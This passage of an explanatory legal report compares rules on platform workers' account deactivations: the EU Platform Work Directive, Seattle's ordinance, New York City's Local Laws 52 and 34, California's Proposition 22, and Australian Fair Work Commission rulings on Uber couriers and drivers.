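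| Reply to a request for review | Without undue delay, and within two weeks of receiving it |
| Correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights | Without delay, and within two weeks of the decision's adoption |
| Compensate the worker if correction is impossible | No limit given |

The deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the deadline for replying to a review request. If a platform closes the courier's account on 1 March and she requests a review on 10 March, it has until 24 March to reply. But if the closure infringed her rights, the platform should have corrected it by 15 March. A platform that uses the full time for its reply could therefore already be in breach when it admits the mistake.

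The duty to correct also applies only if the decision infringes the worker's rights. The recitals mention labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection as examples. A self-employed courier wrongly accused of fraud might rely on data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. But the directive does not require platforms to have just cause for their decisions, so a platform that gives true reasons for a harsh decision, such as closing an account over an average rating just below the minimum, may not have to reverse it.

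The directive does not require a different person to carry out the review, or the platform to keep the account open during it. Article 11 offers compensation only where correction is impossible, which leaves out a courier who gets her account back after missing ten days' work. Article 18 may help her, because it requires countries to provide impartial dispute resolution and adequate compensation when a platform breaches the directive. Courts must also be able to order platforms to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential.

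### Which countries met the deadline

The count of four comes from *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), which the Brussels news site EUobserver published on 3 December. Haász (2026), writing for the Hungarian site 444, repeats the count and names the countries as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had listed only three.

Lithuania accounts for the difference. Its parliament passed the changes on 1 December by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to a parliamentary press release in ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. They apply from January, according to the headline of 15min's *Nuo sausio*. The directive required national rules to be in force by 2 December, so counting Lithuania as on time is slightly lenient.

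Haász reports that elsewhere about ten governments had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already complied with parts of the directive. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had published no draft. Kowalik (2026) noted in *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* that a draft had appeared in Poland by early November, after many months of waiting.

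Estonia's new law requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest them, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). An earlier draft shows how national wording could weaken the right to review. It let a platform and an intermediary agree which of them would carry out the platform's legal duties, and made them jointly liable only if they had no agreement. The Estonian trade union confederation, EAKL (2026), objected that the draft didn't ensure workers would find out about such an agreement, and asked for a right to claim against both companies.

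If the agreement sends a courier to the small fleet company she delivers through, the review could be useless to her, even if she gets a prompt reply. The company may have no access to the platform's fraud records and no power to reopen her account.

### Where a country is late

A courier in Berlin can't yet sue a private platform only for breaking Article 10(5), because the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Until Germany passes a law implementing the directive, she has no enforceable right under it to a human decision or to a reply within two weeks.

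She can still use her rights under the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state. She can also ask a German court to interpret existing contract or employment law in line with the directive, as far as the wording allows. In principle she could claim damages from the German state for failing to act, but few people would sue a government over a few weeks' lost earnings.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission normally responds to a missed deadline with a letter of formal notice. In September, it gave governments two months to answer such letters about other late directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*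 (2026).

Fines can come years after a directive's deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a €34 million fine that the Court of Justice imposed on Germany in 2025 over a directive protecting whistleblowers, more than three years after its deadline. None of the money goes to the people who went without protection.

### What platforms, unions and governments want

Much of the public argument has been about employment status. In February 2024, the French, German, Greek and Estonian governments blocked an earlier version of the directive, according to EU Reporter's *Protections for delivery riders, taxi drivers and carers*, a statement sympathetic to the unions. Fortune (2024) reports that the version governments accepted the next month lets each country decide when a worker counts as an employee. But the articles on automated decisions set the same minimum for the whole EU.

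Platforms mostly defend flexibility. Uber asked governments for laws that protect workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer", according to Delano, a Luxembourg magazine. The delivery company Wolt objected that Estonia's draft law seemed to presume an employment contract whenever platform work was paid, according to ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*. ERR News' *Bolt* reports that Estonia's economy ministry expected the law to have little effect on the business models of Wolt and the ride-hailing company Bolt. A ministry adviser said that workers would first have to want employment contracts, and that courts and labour dispute committees would then decide case by case.

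Some couriers value being able to log in whenever they like, which is a reason to take care over employment status. But it has little bearing on Articles 10 and 11, because a self-employed courier loses no flexibility when a person checks her file before closing her account. The platform pays for that check. Misclassification also costs governments up to €4 billion a year in unpaid taxes and social contributions, according to a Commission estimate cited by Simet and Bacciarelli.

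Unions worry more about weak national laws. According to Stawiska, they warn that some countries plan to use the directive to weaken existing labour law, although the directive says it is not a valid ground for reducing workers' protection. In Italy, the union confederation CGIL (2026) complained in May that an earlier labour decree covered platform work only partially and left out intermediaries. In July, the government sent parliament a separate draft to implement the directive.

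Subcontracting is also the main concern in Germany. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, has called for a draft law and suggested requiring delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour in food delivery. A ban would make clear to couriers which company has to answer a request for review.

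Spain's experience suggests that a good law can achieve little without enforcement. *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?*, published in Social Europe, examines a delivery company after the Riders' Law took effect. It reports changes clearly designed to evade the law, and evidence that the company condoned the use of rented accounts. Labour inspectors and even middle managers knew about the problems, but a year later the authorities had not enforced any penalty against the company.

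The directive makes data protection authorities responsible for enforcing Articles 7 to 11 on data protection matters, with fines up to the GDPR's maximum. These authorities can impose large fines, but they have been slow to do so. Uber's €825 million fine came six years after the first French complaint.

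## Deactivation laws in Seattle, New York City and California

No federal law in the United States gives self-employed couriers anything like the Platform Work Directive's rights to reasons and a review, so some cities and states have written their own rules. Seattle's law for couriers and many other app workers took effect in January 2025, but the city can't yet enforce the law's most important part. New York City passed a stricter law for ride-hailing drivers in January 2026, and a federal judge blocked it a week before it was due to take effect. California voters approved a much vaguer requirement in 2020, and a drivers' group has sued Uber for allegedly ignoring it.

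### How a Seattle courier can challenge a deactivation

Suppose Uber accuses a Seattle courier of fraud because she marked several deliveries as complete ten minutes late, after losing her phone signal in office basements. The city's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance applies to Uber because it covers companies with at least 250 workers worldwide. Under the ordinance, "deactivation" includes temporary blocks as well as closed accounts. The ordinance excludes ride-hailing drivers, who have a separate appeals system under Washington State law.

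Uber must already have given her a written policy specific enough for her to know what to avoid. The policy must also be "reasonably related" to the company's "safe and efficient operations". *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), a ruling on the ordinance by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reproduces the ordinance's list of policies that fail this test. A company may not deactivate people for declining offers, working too few hours or talking to the press about their pay. It generally may not deactivate them based on a background check, unless the check reveals egregious misconduct or another law requires the deactivation.

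A company also may not deactivate a courier solely because of her average customer rating. The city considered it "highly likely" that racial and ethnic bias influences ratings. But a company may still act on ratings if it also reviews the comments that came with them, so it could perhaps comply by having someone read a handful of comments. That would be a weak safeguard, though comments at least show whether customers were unhappy with the courier or with cold food.

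Before an ordinary deactivation, Uber has to investigate fairly and let the courier take part. It must then show that she more likely than not broke the policy, apply the same penalty it applies to others, and consider her work history. In her case, Uber would need stronger evidence that she stalled on purpose than she has that her phone lost its signal. Her time-stamped photos of the food at each door would make that difficult.

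Uber also owes her 14 days' written notice that names the incidents, along with the records it relied on. If the company fails to keep or hand over the required records, the law presumes that it broke the ordinance unless it proves otherwise, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Workers Guide to Deactivation Rights* (2025). The Amsterdam appeal court reached a similar result when Uber couldn't show what its reviewers had done, but Seattle's rule is written into the law, so it doesn't depend on a judge to decide who must prove what.

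A courier has 90 days from the deactivation notice to appeal to the company, which must normally answer within 14 days. If Uber sends the notice on 1 March and she appeals the same day, the answer is due on 15 March, just as the deactivation would take effect. A courier who appeals quickly can therefore win before she loses any income, which hardly any of the workers in the European cases could do. If Uber rejects the appeal or doesn't answer in time, she can complain to the city or sue within three years of the violation. But many platforms' terms require arbitration, which may keep her out of court.

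### The exception for egregious misconduct

If Uber accuses her of egregious misconduct, however, it can deactivate her immediately and investigate afterwards, normally within 14 days. The term covers conduct that endangers someone's safety, intentionally causes economic harm, or is threatening, harassing or abusive. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' fact sheet *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights* lists fraud alongside robbery, kidnapping and sexual violence.

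The courier can therefore lose her notice period over late deliveries, because Uber treats them as a sign of fraud. The guide includes a sample warning in which a platform tells a driver that he "purposefully took more time" over an order. It also warns that a company may call a failed selfie check a safety or security issue. The office reports that most of the deactivations it hears about are for egregious misconduct, which is exempt from the two weeks' notice. Workers who got notice and sorted out the problem have less reason to contact the office, so the share among all deactivations may be lower.

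A short lockout after a failed selfie might not count as a deactivation. The ordinance excludes periods under 48 hours when the app is unavailable for reasons unrelated to the worker's behaviour, and the guide gives "account access or security issues" as an example. A platform could argue that a selfie mismatch is such an issue, and the worker could answer that the app blocked her because of how her own photo looked. If the platform is right, she could lose a Friday and a Saturday night of work without getting any of the rights above.

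### What the city can't investigate until June 2027

The ordinance delays part of the city's enforcement by almost two and a half years. Until 31 May 2027 the Office of Labor Standards can check mainly whether a company followed the right procedure, and only afterwards whether it had a good reason:

| The city can investigate now | The city can investigate from 1 June 2027 |
|---|---|
| Whether workers could read the policy, and whether it relates to safe and efficient operations | Whether the deactivation was unwarranted or discriminatory |
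| Whether the company gave 14 days' notice in ordinary cases | Whether conduct that the company called egregious really was |
| Whether it handed over its records | Whether it investigated fairly and proved the violation |
| Whether it answered the appeal in time | Whether the penalty was consistent and proportionate |
| Whether it retaliated against the worker | |

The second row matters most to our courier. If Uber deactivates her on the spot for fraud, the city can make sure that she received the records and a timely reply, but it can't review whether ten-minute delays amounted to fraud. Uber could pass every check the city can make and still be wrong about the fraud. She can already sue over the reason herself, but if she is losing a few hundred dollars a week, few lawyers will take the case, and she may have to argue it alone before an arbitrator.

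Companies had to send the city their first aggregated reports by 31 July 2025 and must now report every quarter. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the city's overview of the law, gives no totals from these reports. The number of appeals and the share that succeeded would show far more about the ordinance's effect than the number of deactivations, since a drop in deactivations could mean that companies made fewer mistakes or that fewer workers stole.

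Some deactivation figures come from New York, where three companies have sued over a different law. *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, put its deactivation rate at around 5% in the past year, or about 600 of 12,000 workers. Amazon put its rate at about 2.9%, or about 2,100 of 73,400 people who deliver parcels in their own cars. Amazon calls deactivations rare, but a worker who faced the same 3 to 5% risk every year for five years would have a 14 to 23% chance of losing the account at some point. Neither rate shows how many of the deactivated workers had done anything wrong.

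### Uber and Instacart's free speech case against Seattle

Uber sued shortly before Seattle's ordinance took effect, and Instacart joined the case. The companies challenged the ordinance's two rules about written policies, but not its ban on unwarranted deactivations. The two rules require a company to give workers a written policy and to keep it reasonably related to safety and efficiency. Uber and Instacart argued that the rules violated the First Amendment by forcing them to speak and dictating what they said, and that the rules were too vague to follow.

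On 4 March 2026 the appeals court refused to block the ordinance. All three judges thought it was clear enough, but they split two to one on the free-speech claim. Judge Clifton, writing for the majority, reasoned that the law regulates conduct, the deactivation of accounts, and that the written policy is a by-product. Ending a business arrangement expresses no message. Similarly, a ban on race discrimination in hiring regulates hiring, even though it also forces an employer to take down a sign saying "White Applicants Only". Uber may also tell its couriers, next to the required policy, that it thinks the city's rules are wrong.

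Clifton also argued that even if the policy counts as speech, it is commercial speech about the terms of work. A government may require a business to disclose facts of that kind if they are uncontroversial and the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not too burdensome. The majority thought a single web page would be enough to comply. The rule about what a policy may contain affects only speech about deactivations that the city has made unlawful.

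Judge Bennett dissented in part. Bennett thought that writing a policy and giving it to workers is speech, and that the city isn't regulating this speech only as a by-product of regulating deactivations, because until June 2027 it can fine a company for a bad policy but not for an unwarranted deactivation. Bennett also thought the majority's last argument was circular, because the ordinance defines an unwarranted deactivation partly by whether the company has the right kind of policy. Finally, Bennett considered a judgment about which rules serve safety and efficiency to be an opinion, since the two often conflict, as when a courier who runs fewer red lights delivers less food.

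The majority reasonably replied that couriers can already sue over unwarranted deactivations, so the city has postponed only its own fines. But Bennett is right that the delay makes the ordinance look odd. The two sides were closer than the split suggests, because Bennett also accepted that the speech was commercial and that the lenient test for factual disclosures applied. He would have sent the case back for the trial judge to apply that test, and Seattle might well have won there too.

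Uber and Instacart asked the court to reconsider its March ruling. In June Seattle urged it not to, arguing that the companies were trying to turn an ordinary worker protection law into a speech case, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*. The March ruling decided only whether to block the ordinance while the lawsuit continued, so the companies can still challenge the ordinance in the full case. Both have issued deactivation policies, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could understand the rules.

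### New York City's Local Law 52

New York City's law for ride-hailing drivers, Local Law 52 of 2026, would have gone further. Uber and Lyft could remove a driver only for just cause or for a genuine economic reason. Drivers would get 14 days' notice except in cases of egregious misconduct, and could take their case to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection or to court. The law would also let thousands of drivers removed since 2019 ask for their accounts back, according to Quartz (2026).

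Eric Adams, then the mayor, vetoed the law because it would create an expensive and unwieldy bureaucracy. The City Council overwhelmingly overrode the veto in January. Uber and Lyft sued a day apart in June, claiming that the law violates free speech and due process. *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that on 21 July Judge Gregory Woods issued a preliminary injunction, which stops the city from enforcing the law until the lawsuits end.

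Woods relied on a different part of the Constitution from the one at issue in Seattle. It forbids states, and therefore their cities, to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". Read literally, that would rule out most regulation of business, so courts let a law disturb existing contracts if the public benefit is good enough. In outline, the judge's argument runs as follows:

1. Uber and Lyft have contracts with their drivers, and Local Law 52 sharply limits the companies' freedom to end them. Mealey's' *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft* (2026) reports the finding that the law "substantially impairs" these contracts.
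2. A law that impairs contracts severely must advance a broad social or economic interest.
3. Local Law 52 protects a "narrow class of drivers" and doesn't advance such an interest.
4. The companies are therefore likely to win, and the city may not enforce the law in the meantime.

The wording of the third step recalls *Allied Structural Steel v. Spannaus*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota pension law partly because it helped so few people. The third step is also the easiest to dispute. The council meant to protect more than 80,000 drivers, according to Ground News' *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*. Only a small share of them lose their accounts in any year, but every law against unfair dismissal covers many more workers than are dismissed, and it protects all those who would otherwise have to fear a baseless complaint.

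Judge Woods made a better point when faulting the city for failing to calculate the law's adverse effects on people other than drivers. Passengers have an interest in how quickly Uber removes an aggressive driver. If the city never estimated how many such drivers would stay on the road longer, a court has little to weigh against the companies' fears.

The first step, showing that the law impairs the companies' contracts, looks solid for the claims going back to 2019 and weaker for the rest. When courts decide how badly a law impairs a contract, they consider whether the company could have foreseen the law. New York already licenses ride-hailing drivers and sets their minimum pay, so Uber had reason to expect that the city might regulate deactivations too. But the companies ended the older contracts under the rules of the time. According to Wiessner, they might now have to rehire some of those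 drivers solely because they didn't give a notice that no law then required. The city could drop the retroactive claims without reducing the law's protection for current drivers.

It could also apply the law only to contracts that drivers sign after it passes, because the Constitution protects only contracts that already exist. Platforms often update their terms and require workers to accept the new ones before going online. Such a law might therefore cover most drivers within a year or two, although it would give Uber a reason not to update its terms.

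Bhairavi Desai, president of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, called the ruling "misguided". The case is now before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions and workers' rights advocates have asked the court to lift the injunction, which was still in force in early November. The city can't count on an easy win, because in 2021 the same court revived a challenge, also based on the protection of contracts, to a New York City law that had cancelled personal guarantees on some commercial leases during the pandemic.

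The New York and Seattle rulings don't contradict each other, since the judges in Seattle's case considered only arguments about speech and vagueness. A company could still challenge Seattle's ordinance with Woods's argument about contracts, but the challenge would be weaker because the ordinance doesn't allow claims going back to 2019.

### The lawsuit over New York's delivery workers

New York has a companion law for delivery workers, Local Law 34, due to take effect in January 2027. Its main requirements, according to Lebowitz, are 120 days' notice before a permanent deactivation, a reason, milder penalties first, and an independent appeal. On 28 October 2026, Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to stop it. They argue that it violates their constitutional rights by overriding their "business judgments" about who may use their apps. Amazon also cites Woods's injunction, saying the court has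 already blocked a "nearly identical" law.

Sam Levine, who heads the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, promised to defend the law and said that delivery workers deserve "dignity and due process". Sandy Nurse, a council member, accused the companies of spending heavily on lawsuits that they end up losing and settling. Her description may fit some earlier disputes over pay, but it did not fit what happened in July.

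In the new complaint, Uber says it doesn't tell couriers the details when it deactivates them for fraud, because they could use the information to evade its systems. Uber gave the Dutch courts much the same reason, but the courts ordered it to explain the decisions.

### Would these laws keep dangerous drivers at work?

The companies' main public argument is passenger safety. A passenger who takes an Uber at night is alone in a car with a stranger. If the driver assaults her, there is usually no witness, and the company may have only her word against his. As of June 2026, one group of federal cases in San Francisco included 3,571 lawsuits against Uber over alleged sexual misconduct by drivers.

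Insurance Journal's *Uber Sues New York City Over ‘Reckless’ Driver Protection Law* (2026) reports that Uber said in its complaint that New York's law would shield drivers who behave dangerously or threateningly. Lyft also sued, and BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026) reports that both companies claim the law would force them to keep bad drivers. A driver who makes 15 trips a day would carry about 210 more parties of passengers during two weeks' notice. If the accusation against the driver is true, each of those trips is a risk that the company knew about. Wrongly keeping a driver is a worse mistake than wrongly removing one, because the driver may rape somebody, whereas money can largely make up for a removed driver's lost income.

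The part of this argument about notice is weaker than it sounds, because both Seattle's ordinance and Local Law 52 drop the notice period for egregious misconduct. In Seattle an allegation is enough, so if a customer accuses a courier of assault, the company can block the courier immediately instead of waiting two weeks, and investigate afterwards. New York's exception should work similarly for drivers. A 120-day notice period for couriers would be far more worrying without such an exception, but Local Law 34 should contain one if it is nearly identical to the drivers' law, as Amazon says.

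The exception doesn't cover every case. Three passengers might report, months apart, that a driver asked where they lived and whether they were single. None of the conversations is clearly harassment, but taken together they may lead the company to decide it doesn't want him driving women home. It could remove him after two weeks' notice, but he would keep driving until then, and the company would have to prove its case if he appealed.

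The companies' best argument is about the standard of proof. Suppose an investigator concludes that there is a 40% chance that a driver groped a passenger. If the rule requires a violation to be more likely than not, as Seattle's does, the company has to let the driver back, though most passengers would refuse to get into that car. Lowering the standard for everybody would be a bad solution, since at 40% the driver is more likely innocent than guilty, and many innocent people would lose their work. A city could set a lower standard for accusations of violence only, perhaps with compensation for drivers whom the company removes without proof. Seattle faces this problem even though its ordinance excludes ride-hailing. The city's guide says that the ordinance probably covers child care, cleaning and home repair, and those workers may spend hours in a customer's home.

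The companies also say that safety and fraud together account for more than 92% of deactivations, according to Ground News. They offer this as a reason not to regulate deactivations, but the figure combines very different accusations. A driver who invents a cleaning fee cheats Uber and a passenger out of money but doesn't physically endanger anyone. Without separate numbers for safety and fraud, the 92% figure doesn't show how many deactivations protect people from physical harm. It also counts accusations, and appeals are meant to determine which of those are true.

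The risk to customers who report workers is harder to address. Instacart argues that even "limited detail" can let a worker "identify the customers who filed the report". This is plausible, since someone who delivered groceries to four homes on a given Tuesday needs only the date to narrow the complaint to those households. A woman who reported him for harassment has good reason to be afraid, and the next woman may decide not to report at all. But if the company withholds the date, an innocent worker can't look for his dashcam footage or messages from that day.

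An outside reviewer could read the complaint in confidence and question each side separately, though the accused worker might still guess who had complained. Removing names works better for minor complaints. The Amsterdam court let Uber leave out the passenger and the trip when showing drivers the text of their ratings, and a driver can still learn from that text why people find him rude.

Many disputes involve no complainant to protect. A failed selfie check, an expired licence or a delivery that was too slow according to GPS involves only the worker and the company's records. The safety argument is therefore no reason to refuse our Seattle courier the list of disputed deliveries. Lawmakers could strongly protect complainants in cases of alleged violence or harassment and still require full disclosure in other cases.

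Los Deliveristas Unidos, a New York group that organises couriers, has its own safety argument. It says that companies use the threat of deactivation to make people ride faster and take more orders, which endangers them and everyone else on the street. A courier who could lose her account for being late would plausibly run more red lights, but neither the group nor the city has estimated in this dispute how many crashes a deactivation law would prevent.

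### California's Proposition 22

California's rule comes from Proposition 22, a ballot measure that voters passed in November 2020. Uber, Lyft and other platforms sponsored the measure and spent about $200 million on it. It classes app-based drivers and couriers as independent contractors if the platforms meet certain conditions, and gives the workers some benefits in return. It also allows a platform to end a worker's contract only on grounds that the contract specifies, and requires an appeals process for workers who are removed.

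In April 2026 Rideshare Drivers United, an organisation of California drivers, sued Uber, alleging that the company has no appeals process. Uber has said elsewhere that it resolves 99% of appeals in the United States within three days, so the dispute may depend largely on what counts as an appeal. The measure sets no deadline or standard of proof, gives workers no right to see the evidence, and doesn't require a new reviewer or one from outside the company.

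On a loose reading, almost any channel for complaints would satisfy Proposition 22's requirement for an appeals process, even one like Manjang's exchange with support agents who couldn't see his facial verification records. That reading would give drivers very little. A court could instead hold that an appeal requires someone with the evidence and the authority to reverse the decision to reconsider it. This is the more natural meaning of the word, and it fits the measure's limit on the grounds for removal, which would mean little if nobody checked whether a ground applied.

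Uber campaigned for Proposition 22, which requires an appeals process, and this weakens any claim by the company that appeals themselves endanger passengers. Uber can still consistently object to outside hearings or long notice periods, which the measure doesn't mention. If the drivers win, they might get only an order that Uber set up an appeals process. People who lost their accounts years ago would then have to appeal to Uber, and the contract that Uber wrote would still define the grounds for removing them.

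## Appeals decided outside the company, and how often they succeed

Since February 2025, Australian platform workers have been able to go to the Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal that also hears employees' unfair dismissal claims. In Washington State, ride-hailing drivers can take a dispute to a panel with a neutral member. Under California's Proposition 22, by contrast, drivers appeal to the company that removed them. Workers have won many of the cases decided outside the company, often because the company couldn't prove its accusation or had never properly told them what it was. These wins show that companies' own reviews miss mistakes, but they don't show what share of all deactivations are mistaken.

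### Who can claim in Australia

Australian law protects "employee-like" workers, so couriers don't have to prove that they are employees. *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a Fair Work Commission ruling on an Uber driver's case, explains that these are self-employed people who work through a platform and meet at least two of three conditions: little bargaining power, earnings no higher than those of an employee doing comparable work, and little authority over how they do the job. Most couriers should meet two of these easily. They must also have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months and earn less than an annual limit.

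The law counts a suspension as a deactivation if it leaves the worker unable to work. A courier who fails a selfie check could therefore have a claim, but a tribunal that takes months is little help to someone locked out for an evening.

The worker has 21 days to apply, and the Commission extends the deadline only in exceptional circumstances. It can waive the application fee for serious hardship, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Unfair deactivation or termination*. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), an automated summary of a ruling, describes an Uber Eats driver who applied 64 days late. He cited a death in the family, his mental health, lack of money and his attempts to settle the matter with Uber, but the Commission rejected the claim. A worker who uses the company's own appeal first can therefore lose the right to an outside one. Another Fair Work Mate summary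 describes a driver who started on 8 November 2025 and lost his account on 3 May 2026, five days short of six months, so the Commission couldn't consider whether Uber had treated him fairly.

Once a worker applies, the Commission asks the platform to respond within seven days. The two sides can try to settle in a private conference with a conciliator, who can suggest terms but can't impose them. If they don't settle, a member of the Commission hears the evidence and decides.

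### What the Deactivation Code requires

The Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code tells platforms how to remove someone fairly. It generally requires these steps:

1. The platform warns the worker, giving the reason in enough detail for a reasonable person to understand it.
2. If it still wants to remove the worker, it sends a preliminary notice and invites a response.
3. It considers the response.
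4. It sends its final decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

A platform may skip the warning if it reasonably believes the conduct justifies an immediate suspension, or that it can't be expected to let the worker continue. It may also withhold information about a person if it reasonably believes disclosure could endanger that person.

If the platform followed the Code, the law treats the deactivation as fair and the platform wins. If it didn't, the Commission considers whether there was a valid reason, whether the platform followed the relevant steps, and anything else that matters. The platform has to prove that the worker more likely than not did what it alleges, and honestly believing it isn't enough. The Commission also expects stronger evidence for more serious accusations.

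Serious misconduct is treated separately. Uber accused a driver named Al Hussein of sexually inappropriate behaviour. According to the Fair Work Commission, Uber argued that the Code didn't apply at all and that the removal therefore couldn't be unfair. If tribunals held that an accusation alone was enough to stop the Code from applying, platforms would have a reason to describe ordinary complaints as serious misconduct, much as they can under Seattle's exception for egregious misconduct.

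### Zeeshan Khan and the two complaints

The Fair Work Commission's *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) shows how the Code works in a difficult case. Khan had delivered for Uber Eats since 2022 and lost his account in July 2025 after two customers complained about him. He represented himself. This is what the customers reported and what Uber told him before it began the process of removing him:

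| | The customer's report | What Uber told Khan |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | He offered $100 for a kiss, wouldn't leave, and kept calling | "Inappropriate behaviour", then possible "unwanted sexual comments" |
| July 2025 | At 1am on a dark road he asked whether she was alone and had family nearby, and wanted her Snapchat | "Inappropriate behaviour", then "personal questions", and the date |

Khan had made 15 to 20 deliveries on the night of the second complaint. When an Uber agent phoned, he asked which delivery it was about, and the agent refused to say. He guessed that the complaint came from a male customer who had seemed drunk and angry, and defended his conduct on that delivery. The complainant was a woman. The agent promised to take note of what he said but didn't mention that he had the wrong incident. By then Uber had written to the woman that "this behaviour will not be tolerated".

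Just after midnight on 20 July, Uber warned Khan and reopened his account. At 1.24pm the same day it suspended him again and told him it was considering removing him. Uber's witness explained that two separate teams had made these decisions.

Commissioner Sloan found that neither warning gave Khan enough information to understand it, so Uber had broken the Code. Sloan then had to decide whether the two incidents had happened, though neither customer testified. For the 2024 complaint, Uber had two consistent messages from the customer and trip data placing Khan at the address for about five minutes, which Uber's witness called unusually long. Sloan decided, "very much on balance", that the incident had happened. The 2025 complaint rested on a single message, and Sloan held that this didn't prove the incident had happened. Even if it had, it wouldn't have been serious enough to justify removing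 Khan.

Uber had let Khan back with a warning after the 2024 incident, so the removal depended on the second complaint, which Uber couldn't prove. Sloan ordered Uber to reopen the account.

The result is uncomfortable because the Commission reinstated a courier after finding that he had probably offered a customer money for a kiss. But Uber had known of the allegation for eleven months and let him keep delivering. It could have put the allegation to him properly in 2024 and removed him then if his answer was unconvincing.

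Uber's witness said that agents are extremely cautious with customers' details because couriers know where customers live. Sloan accepted the concern but thought Uber had taken it too far. The witness agreed that an agent could have told Khan, without identifying the woman, that he was describing the wrong delivery.

### Umair Ayyub and the 85% rating

Umair Ayyub, a courier in Canberra, lost his Uber Eats account over customer ratings and was not accused of misconduct. HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that Uber required 85% of his ratings to be a thumbs-up. Uber introduced this threshold in late 2024 but told him about it only in February 2025, and it counted some ratings from before he knew.

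Customers and merchants rated only 7.2% of his deliveries. Of the last 100 ratings before the preliminary notice, 20 were negative, and nine of those had no explanation. One merchant complained that he had no delivery bag, but he said he always used one, and nobody challenged that.

Uber also required 85% positive ratings over the last ten rated trips, a rule it never disclosed. A courier could have one thumbs-down in those ten, but not two. If each rating had a 90% chance of being positive, the courier would still fail a given set of ten about 26% of the time by chance. Recovering would also be slow, because so few people leave ratings that collecting ten new ones takes about 140 deliveries.

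Software handled everything up to and including the preliminary notice. Reviewers in the Philippines or India then read Ayyub's reply. They could consider only five prescribed matters, which didn't include his explanations about parking, traffic and apartment buildings.

In April 2026 a Full Bench, the three-member panel that hears appeals within the Commission, ruled the removal unfair. It held that the Code requires the platform to weigh up what matters in the case, and that only a person can do this. The ruling is clearer than the EU's Platform Work Directive, which requires a human decision without specifying how much thought it needs. A reviewer who is not allowed to consider the worker's explanation evidently does not meet the Code's requirement.

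Ayyub lost at first, in January 2026. The Commission had found the 85% threshold reasonable in two earlier cases, in which the drivers represented themselves. Ayyub had the Transport Workers' Union (TWU) and a barrister, who raised issues that nobody had argued before. A count of outcomes up to March 2026 would therefore include losses on a point that the Full Bench later decided differently.

### A driver who lost at every level

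An Uber driver named Anwar lost his account in September 2025 after four passengers complained that he was rude and aggressive. One complaint involved suggestive remarks to two young women. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026) reports that Uber sent him a preliminary notice and considered his reply before removing him.

The Commission rejected his claim. Fair Work Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), which appears to summarise the same case, says that Uber won because it had followed the Code by warning him, giving him a preliminary notice and considering his answers. Since following the Code is a complete defence, Uber could win without proving that the complaints were true. Four separate complaints are harder to dismiss than one, so they may well have been true, but Uber's win doesn't show that they were.

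A Full Bench refused Anwar permission to appeal. In November 2026 the Federal Court dismissed his challenge, finding that it had no reasonable prospects of success, and ordered him to pay costs. He had prepared his arguments with a large language model, which the court blamed for some of his misconceptions. Free drafting help can therefore become expensive for a worker without a lawyer if it encourages him to continue a hopeless case.

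### When the passengers don't testify

Uber says the Australian system puts dangerous drivers back on the road. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) describes one of the rulings Uber objects to. Over four months, three passengers accused a driver of speeding while using his phone, and one said he was texting and using YouTube. Uber recorded him driving at 93km/h in a 60 zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone.

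Commissioner Crawford ordered Uber to take the driver back. He had denied everything and had a spotless record over 6,000 trips, and the passengers didn't give evidence. Crawford also found that Uber hadn't supplied enough raw driving data to support its speed figures or given the driver enough detail to answer the complaints.

Three passengers independently describing the same behaviour is fairly strong evidence, and much stronger if the speeds are right. Most people would prefer not to ride with this driver. But Uber held the data that could have settled the matter. GPS readings can jump or place a car on the wrong road, so a speed summary can't replace the underlying position data. If the complete record supports Uber, the company should have produced it, which would not have required a frightened passenger to testify.

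Uber was appealing in September 2026 and wanted the government to change the law. The Commission had recently reinstated several other drivers who had been cut off after passengers complained, including one facing 16 misconduct allegations. Michael Kaine, the TWU's national secretary, blamed Uber's "inconsistent, opaque processes" and called for people rather than algorithms to handle complaints.

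### What a successful worker gets back

The Commission can order a platform to reopen the account and restore lost pay, but it can't award compensation for distress. In Hotak's case it also lacked the power to make Uber remove a passenger's negative review, according to HR Leader.

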